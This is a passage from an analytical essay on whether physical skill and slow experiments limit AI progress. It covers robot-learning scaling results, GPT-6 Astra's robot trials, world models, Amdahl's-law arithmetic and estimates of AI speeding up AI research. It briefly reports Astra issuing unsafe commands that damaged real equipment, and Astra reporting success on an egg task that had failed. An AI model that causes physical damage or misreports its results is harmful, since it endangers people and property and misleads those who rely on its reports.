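For the case for scaling, the most interesting experiment is the one by Yu and colleagues, because they kept the robot data fixed and changed only the vision-language model. They compared models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. On one set of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded this often:

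| Demonstrations per task | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |

The largest model did slightly better with 10 demonstrations than the smallest did with 50. Greater knowledge from text and images therefore partly made up for a lack of physical practice, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the efficiency claim.

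Success rose less consistently with model size in changed scenes. When Yu and colleagues altered the objects or surroundings without retraining the models, the largest model succeeded 45.1% of the time and no other model exceeded 31.3%. But a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded only 22.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% for a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family. Size may not explain all of the largest model's advantage, because that model also came from a different developer and took in more than twice as many tokens per observation in the one test where the researchers reported the count.

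On a real robot that had to plug in a phone charger, the largest model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the smallest in 4. A much smaller model trained on a great deal of robot data succeeded in 8. When the researchers moved the charger or the socket away from the usual positions, the largest model succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, the smallest in 5, and the model with extensive robot training in 7. These samples are too small to show whether the largest model is better than the one with extensive robot training, so extensive robot experience may be about as useful for this job as extensive knowledge from the web.

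### Precision and the sense of touch

For precise work, the amount of data needed may grow much faster than a power law implies. Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a peg into a hole and varied the clearance *P* between them. The number of demonstrations *N* needed for a given success rate followed

log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *m*, *n* and *c* are fitted constants. As *P* approaches *c*, the required data grow without limit. For this task *c* was 2.35 millimetres, and for a success rate of 50% *m* was 8.59 and *n* was 7.62. With logarithms to base 2, which the success rates in the paper imply, the formula gives:

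| Clearance | Demonstrations needed to succeed half the time |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | about 430 |
| 5 mm | about 1,900 |
| 4 mm | about 7,300 |
| 3 mm | about 1.9 million |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 4 millimetres. More importantly, *c* is not fixed by the task. Xu and colleagues lowered it by adding a camera to the robot's wrist or by using better demonstrations. Better sensing still helped where more data had almost stopped helping. They used the same small network throughout, so the study does not show whether a large pretrained model would also lower *c*.

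Companies hope that humanoid robots will learn skilled handwork from videos of people. Rodney Brooks, who built the six-legged robot Genghis, argues in his 2025 essay "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity" that such work depends on touch, which videos don't record. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and he describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. He also points out that deep learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture and prepare such data, and that nobody has done this for touch.

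Brooks's argument about data is convincing, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit, because engineers can add touch sensors and record what they measure. The person with numb fingers also eventually lit the match, and Generalist's results suggest that a robot can do a fair amount of useful handwork with simple grippers.

### Language models in charge of robots

Researchers can also test whether a system without a body understands the physical world by having it control a robot. In Andon Labs' Butter-Bench, from October 2025, language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner and had to carry out parts of a household errand, such as finding the butter and delivering it to the right person. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%. The models had the most trouble planning movements in several stages and responding to social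 cues, such as by waiting for someone to take the butter.

In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) had GPT-5.1, a model trained on text and images, control a small wheeled robot with a camera. It found and touched a toy penguin in four of five trials. When told to knock the penguin over, it succeeded fully in two of five. In one trial the robot drove forward until the penguin was out of view, and the model correctly inferred that the penguin was now to the left. In another, the model bumped into the penguin, reversed to check whether it had fallen, found it upright and hit it again. But the model often drove forward before turning to face the penguin, and once it went after a different penguin in the background.

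Spinelli and Martins think their results challenge the view that such abilities require a body. Ten trials without a human comparison are weak evidence about reliability, but they show that the abilities can occur.

Newer models perform much better. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. It compared Astra with 40 policies, which are programs trained to choose a robot's movements. Astra received no robot training for the test, and ordinary software converted the hand positions it chose into joint movements. The table compares Astra's success rate with DM0.5's, the best of the trained policies overall.

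| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Changed scenes and objects | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 0.9% with the same controls, so general progress in AI apparently improved physical performance roughly 25-fold. The comparison with trained policies is not quite fair, because Astra also received written descriptions of the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tried Astra on real robots, it issued unsafe commands that damaged equipment, and they stopped the test.

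A month later, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reported that Astra had a success rate of 81.9% on RoboDojo. The rate was higher because Astra could prepare notes and programs by studying the demonstrations that other developers use for training, and because it had up to ten times as many steps to finish. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, since Astra often noticed mistakes and tried again. The demonstrations need careful preparation to be useful. Zhang and colleagues had simply shown Astra one example of each task, and its success rate fell.

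The same report describes trials with eight kinds of real robot set-up, where safety limits and wear make repeated attempts impractical and demonstrations are expensive. Astra did well at picking things up from a table but poorly at handling soft objects, making precise contact and completing long jobs. It also often failed to detect whether it had succeeded.

It is slow, too. In tests of walking by the Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each:

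250 × 39.86 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

The simulated world stood still while Astra thought. None of its five attempts reached the end of the course.

### World models and the problem of generalisation

Some researchers who doubt that language models can master the physical world have started companies to build alternatives. LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs because he thinks an agent needs to predict the consequences of its actions before it acts. According to 文汇报, he also thinks predicting every pixel is wasteful, because a person who imagines a falling glass does not imagine the position of each splinter. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), hides part of a video and predicts a compressed description of the missing part. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs to develop "spatial intelligence". In an essay quoted in ABC News'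 *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), she writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time".

LeCun and Li disagree with language-model companies about what to train and on which data. They do not argue that scaling fails in general, and the results from *RoboJEPA* suggest that more computation also improves the kind of model LeCun favours. A world model also doesn't need a body if it can learn from video and other agents' actions. Melanie Mitchell, who is more sceptical, complains that whenever AI systems do something badly, people say that world models will fix it, although nobody has settled what such models should represent.

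Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that the biggest bottleneck for robots is that they do not generalise well enough. The RoboDojo results support this for trained policies, the best of which succeeded at only 2% of the open-ended tasks. Astra's results, published a month later, suggest that general models can supply much of the missing flexibility, though not the precision. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that larger policies alone will not be enough, because robots must also check their work and recover from mistakes. It found no evidence of a robot working unattended for long periods across a broad range of jobs.

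### Would success refute embodied cognition?

If robots become as skilled as people, both supporters and critics of embodied cognition could cite this as evidence for their view. Supporters could point out that the systems improved once they had bodies, and critics could reply that engineers added the bodies to systems that were already intelligent.

One way to decide between them is to check whether learning from text and images helps with physical tasks, and whether physical experience helps with other kinds of thinking. Learning from text and images clearly helps with physical tasks, as the experiments with ScaleVLA and Astra show. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a system without a body learns nothing real about the world. There is much less evidence that physical experience improves other abilities. Yu and colleagues froze the vision-language model while the action head learned,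 so the robot's experience could not have changed the larger model. Astra's parameters also stayed fixed throughout its tests. Generalist trains its models on physical experience from the start and believes that "all the knowledge on Wikipedia" makes sense only with such experience, but its published results concern manual tasks. A better test would train two otherwise identical models, one with a robot's experience and one without, and compare them on mathematics, planning and science.

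The results support the domain claim. Policies that had practised moving were better than Astra at precise work, and even GEN-1, which learned from half a million hours of people's movements, needed an hour with its own robot for each task. The results also support the emphasis on sensorimotor coupling, since much of Astra's success came from watching what happened and correcting itself. When Zhang and colleagues secretly reversed the directions of its controls, it still completed four of eight tasks that it could normally do. But Brooks's early robots worked without large internal models, whereas the best current designs combine tight sensorimotor coupling with an enormous amount of stored knowledge.

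### Directing other people's hands

A superintelligence might not need physical skill of its own, because superintelligence is usually defined in terms of intellectual tasks. A system can also make a machine useful without controlling every movement. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the Galbot team found that Astra succeeded 26% of the time alone and 48% of the time when it supervised a trained policy, π0.5. The policy's own published success rate, adjusted to the same tasks, was about 16%. Astra left 86% of the movements to the policy and stepped in for the rest, for example to correct the target of a grasp.

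A system that reacts too slowly to control a robot directly can write a program to do it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra had to play a piano with two simulated hands. It wrote a program that sent the hands new commands every twentieth of a second, rather than choosing each movement itself, and improved the program by trial and error. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) calls this kind of process physical recursive self-improvement. A system that excels at software could therefore design robot controllers much as human engineers do, and it might eventually solve the problem of physical skill that way.

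To direct others, though, a system has to be able to tell what needs doing and whether they have done it. Astra is still weak at this. In one trial, it had to stand an egg upright and reported success while the egg lay on its side. In another test, it left a refrigerator open because it had lost track of a change it had caused. A human worker would notice and report such problems, so a system that directs people can rely on their perception as well as their physical skill. A system that directs only robots would first have to learn to detect these problems itself.

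## How far physical experiments limit the speed of progress

A system that directs skilled people and robots still has to wait for physical processes to finish. Human cells in a dish, for example, typically take about a day to divide, and more thinking doesn't make them divide faster. The claim that physical experiments limit the speed of progress is based on delays like this.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

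Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote the best-known analysis of these delays in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The system has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people which experiments to run.

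Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal return to labour. It can be close to zero, for example when an air force hires more pilots but has no planes for them. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much more of it would help with a task and how soon. He lists five factors that can keep the returns low:

- Cells, animals and machines run at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
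- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring the starting point 1,000 times as accurately extends a forecast by only about ten days.
- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

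Amodei thinks that a capable system would eventually find ways around many of these obstacles, for instance by developing a test on cells to replace one on live animals. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. His main argument is that more than half of the field's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new technique. He argues that these discoveries are delayed more by a lack of insight than by slow experiments. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes.

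This is plausible for techniques that were within reach and overlooked. But CRISPR was chosen in hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many curiosities in bacteria, and finding the useful ones would have taken experiments as well as insight.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a share *p* of a project stays at its old pace and the rest goes *s* times as fast. The overall speed-up is

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

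Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of a project and an AI system does everything else 100 times as fast, the speed-up is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8

If waiting on experiments takes up 20% of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking could speed the project up by a factor of at most 1/0.2 = 5. Once thinking is fast, nearly all further gains must come from shorter waits. The table shows how a project that used to take ten years might speed up if each new method halves the remaining wait.

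| Change, added to those above it | Waiting | Other work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 8 years | 1 |
| Other work goes 100 times as fast | 2 years | 0.08 years | 4.8 |
| Better choice of experiments | 1 year | 0.08 years | 9.3 |
| Simulation in place of some experiments | 0.5 years | 0.08 years | 17 |
| Laboratories working in parallel | 0.25 years | 0.08 years | 30 |

Each way of reducing delays from physical experiments has limits. Choosing experiments well helps most when one result can rule out many possibilities. Simulation needs known rules or enough data to learn them. Laboratories working in parallel can test a hundred compounds in the time it takes to test one, but they cannot speed up a study of several generations of mice, because each generation must mature before it can breed.

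Under this formula, Amodei's tenfold speed-up requires that unavoidable waiting make up no more than about a tenth of biological research. He offers no measurement of that share. A fixed share may also be the wrong model. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both could mean a hundredfold speed-up, so something else must separate them. He describes a roughly constant delay, because experiments and equipment have to go through some number of rounds, with a great deal of work happening in parallel. If the delay is four years and work otherwise goes 200 times as fast, 1,000 years of progress takes

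4 + 1,000/200 = 9 years

while 100 years of progress takes 4.5 years. In this model, waiting matters most in the first few years after a superhuman system arrives.

Clinical trials may seem impossible to hurry, but Amodei argues that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. By a common rule of thumb, the number of patients needed in each group is about

16 / *d*²

where *d* is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A drug with an effect of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, and one with an effect of 1 needs only 16. Better drugs would therefore need smaller trials. The mRNA vaccines against COVID, which worked very well, gained approval in nine months.

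However, safety testing sets a separate minimum trial size. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people. Even a highly effective drug may also take a long time to show its benefit, especially if it is meant to slow ageing.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

In September 2026, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues reported in *AI in Science* on a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

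Amdahl's law would predict a growing backlog of untested ideas, but discovery can still speed up while the backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and one idea in ten is right. If AI doubles the supply to 20 ideas a month, the backlog grows by ten a month, and a laboratory that picks ideas at random still makes one discovery a month on average. But if AI also ranks the ideas well enough that both of the right ones are among the ten tested, discoveries double while the backlog grows just as fast.

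The survey can't show which of these is happening, because it measured scientists' impressions, not the number of discoveries. Hall adds that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Among scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work.

So far, scientists mostly use general chatbots for tasks that involve no waiting. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Of the scientists who answered its survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But all of them had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists. Codreanu, interviewed in *The Next Bottleneck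 in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), said that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do well.

Automated laboratories can shorten the wait for experimental results. In 2025 a team at North Carolina State University described one that makes tiny semiconductor crystals by mixing chemicals in a continuous flow, with software choosing the next mixture. Earlier systems measured the result only after each reaction finished. The new one measures every half second during the reaction, which yields at least ten times as much data in the same time.

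In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The model designed experiments, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next round. After testing more than 36,000 mixtures, the system could make the test protein for 40% less than the previous lowest cost. People still had to handle some materials and improve the procedures.

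Both laboratories produced more information in the same time, although the chemistry itself ran no faster. Both also worked with liquids that machines can pump and results that instruments can read. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. More general ones would need robots with better hands, since even GPT-6 Astra could not put tubes into a rack.

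Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed some findings produced by AI systems, but that evidence of a full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. Biomedical tests, unlike proof checks, are slow and expensive and give only part of the answer. Thirty successive experiments of a month each take two and a half years, while thirty attempts at a proof might take an afternoon.

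### Research on AI itself

AI research is unusual among experimental sciences because its experiments run on computers. A researcher can test a new training method by training a small model with it. If AI can speed up any experimental science, it should be able to speed up this one, and the fourth step in the case for scaling depends on its doing so. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than many people imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish in AI research too.

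METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the best outside evidence. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with the earlier trend on Anthropic's capability index:

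| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. But the public evidence is heavily redacted and mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may have sped up less.

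OpenAI has published measurements of its own. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work in its research organisation. A follow-up of the same name in November estimated how often agents finished research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

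| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that the rise may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers gave to agents. In September the company predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law implies. Agents were still doing very little high-level planning.

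### Whether computation for experiments is a bottleneck

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold to double the company's progress. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes partly from larger amounts of training computation and partly from better methods, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the second. If methods used to supply half of the progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
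2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computation). With computation unchanged, a rate two to three times as high needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

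She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects to such extrapolations. Engineers using AI can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but they still need time on a computing cluster, electric power and clean data to run it. Faster labour therefore increases demand for hardware.

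Cotra's formula already includes computation, so the disagreement is mainly about how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of it. In her formula it always can to some extent, perhaps because researchers with more time to think design more informative experiments. In Amdahl's law it cannot. Thomas Kwa, whose modelling some of his colleagues at METR dispute, discusses a strict case of this kind for programming. If half of the work is something other than coding and cannot be hurried, no improvement in coding can more than double the output. The two assumptions soon lead to very different results:

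| Speed-up of labour | Overall speed-up if the other half cannot be hurried | Overall speed-up in Cotra's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 |

METR's estimates are too uncertain to distinguish between them. If research at Anthropic speeds up much further without a matching increase in computation, that would be strong evidence against the strict version, at least if the share is as large as a half.

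A survey at OpenAI gives some reason to doubt the tenfold figure. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computation, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. Under Cotra's formula, agents that just offset the lost computation multiply labour by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and agents that just offset the lost staff multiply it by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. But the question was hypothetical, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit less from agents than Anthropic's do.

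Computation also seems to be scarce already. In August, new security rules limited experiments with OpenAI's Astra models, and the processors assigned to them in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so its researchers apparently had other experiments ready to run. OpenAI calls computation "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. Companies can relieve the shortage only by using their processors more efficiently or by getting more of them, and new chips and power stations take time to build.

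### Delay to superintelligence or to its effects

The speed claim applies most strongly where experiments are slow, must be done in sequence and cannot be simulated well on a computer. This is true of much of medicine and of any physics that needs a new accelerator. The claim hardly applies to mathematics or most software. Some chemistry falls in between, because automated laboratories can already run many experiments quickly. AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine, except that large experiments have to wait for processors.

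A system is superintelligent if it far outperforms the best humans, who also have to test a drug to learn how it will turn out. It could therefore be better than any biologist at designing experiments and interpreting results and still have to wait for each result. The research needed to build such a system runs mainly on computers, so slow-growing cells and long trials would probably not delay it much, though a shortage of chips or electricity could. François Chollet's argument that the environment limits intelligence is therefore more convincing about what a superintelligence could accomplish in its first years than about whether anyone could build one.

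A superintelligent system would produce new proofs and programs long before new drugs and chips. The wait for chips could also slow the system's own improvement, because AI research would have to use existing hardware until factories could produce something better.
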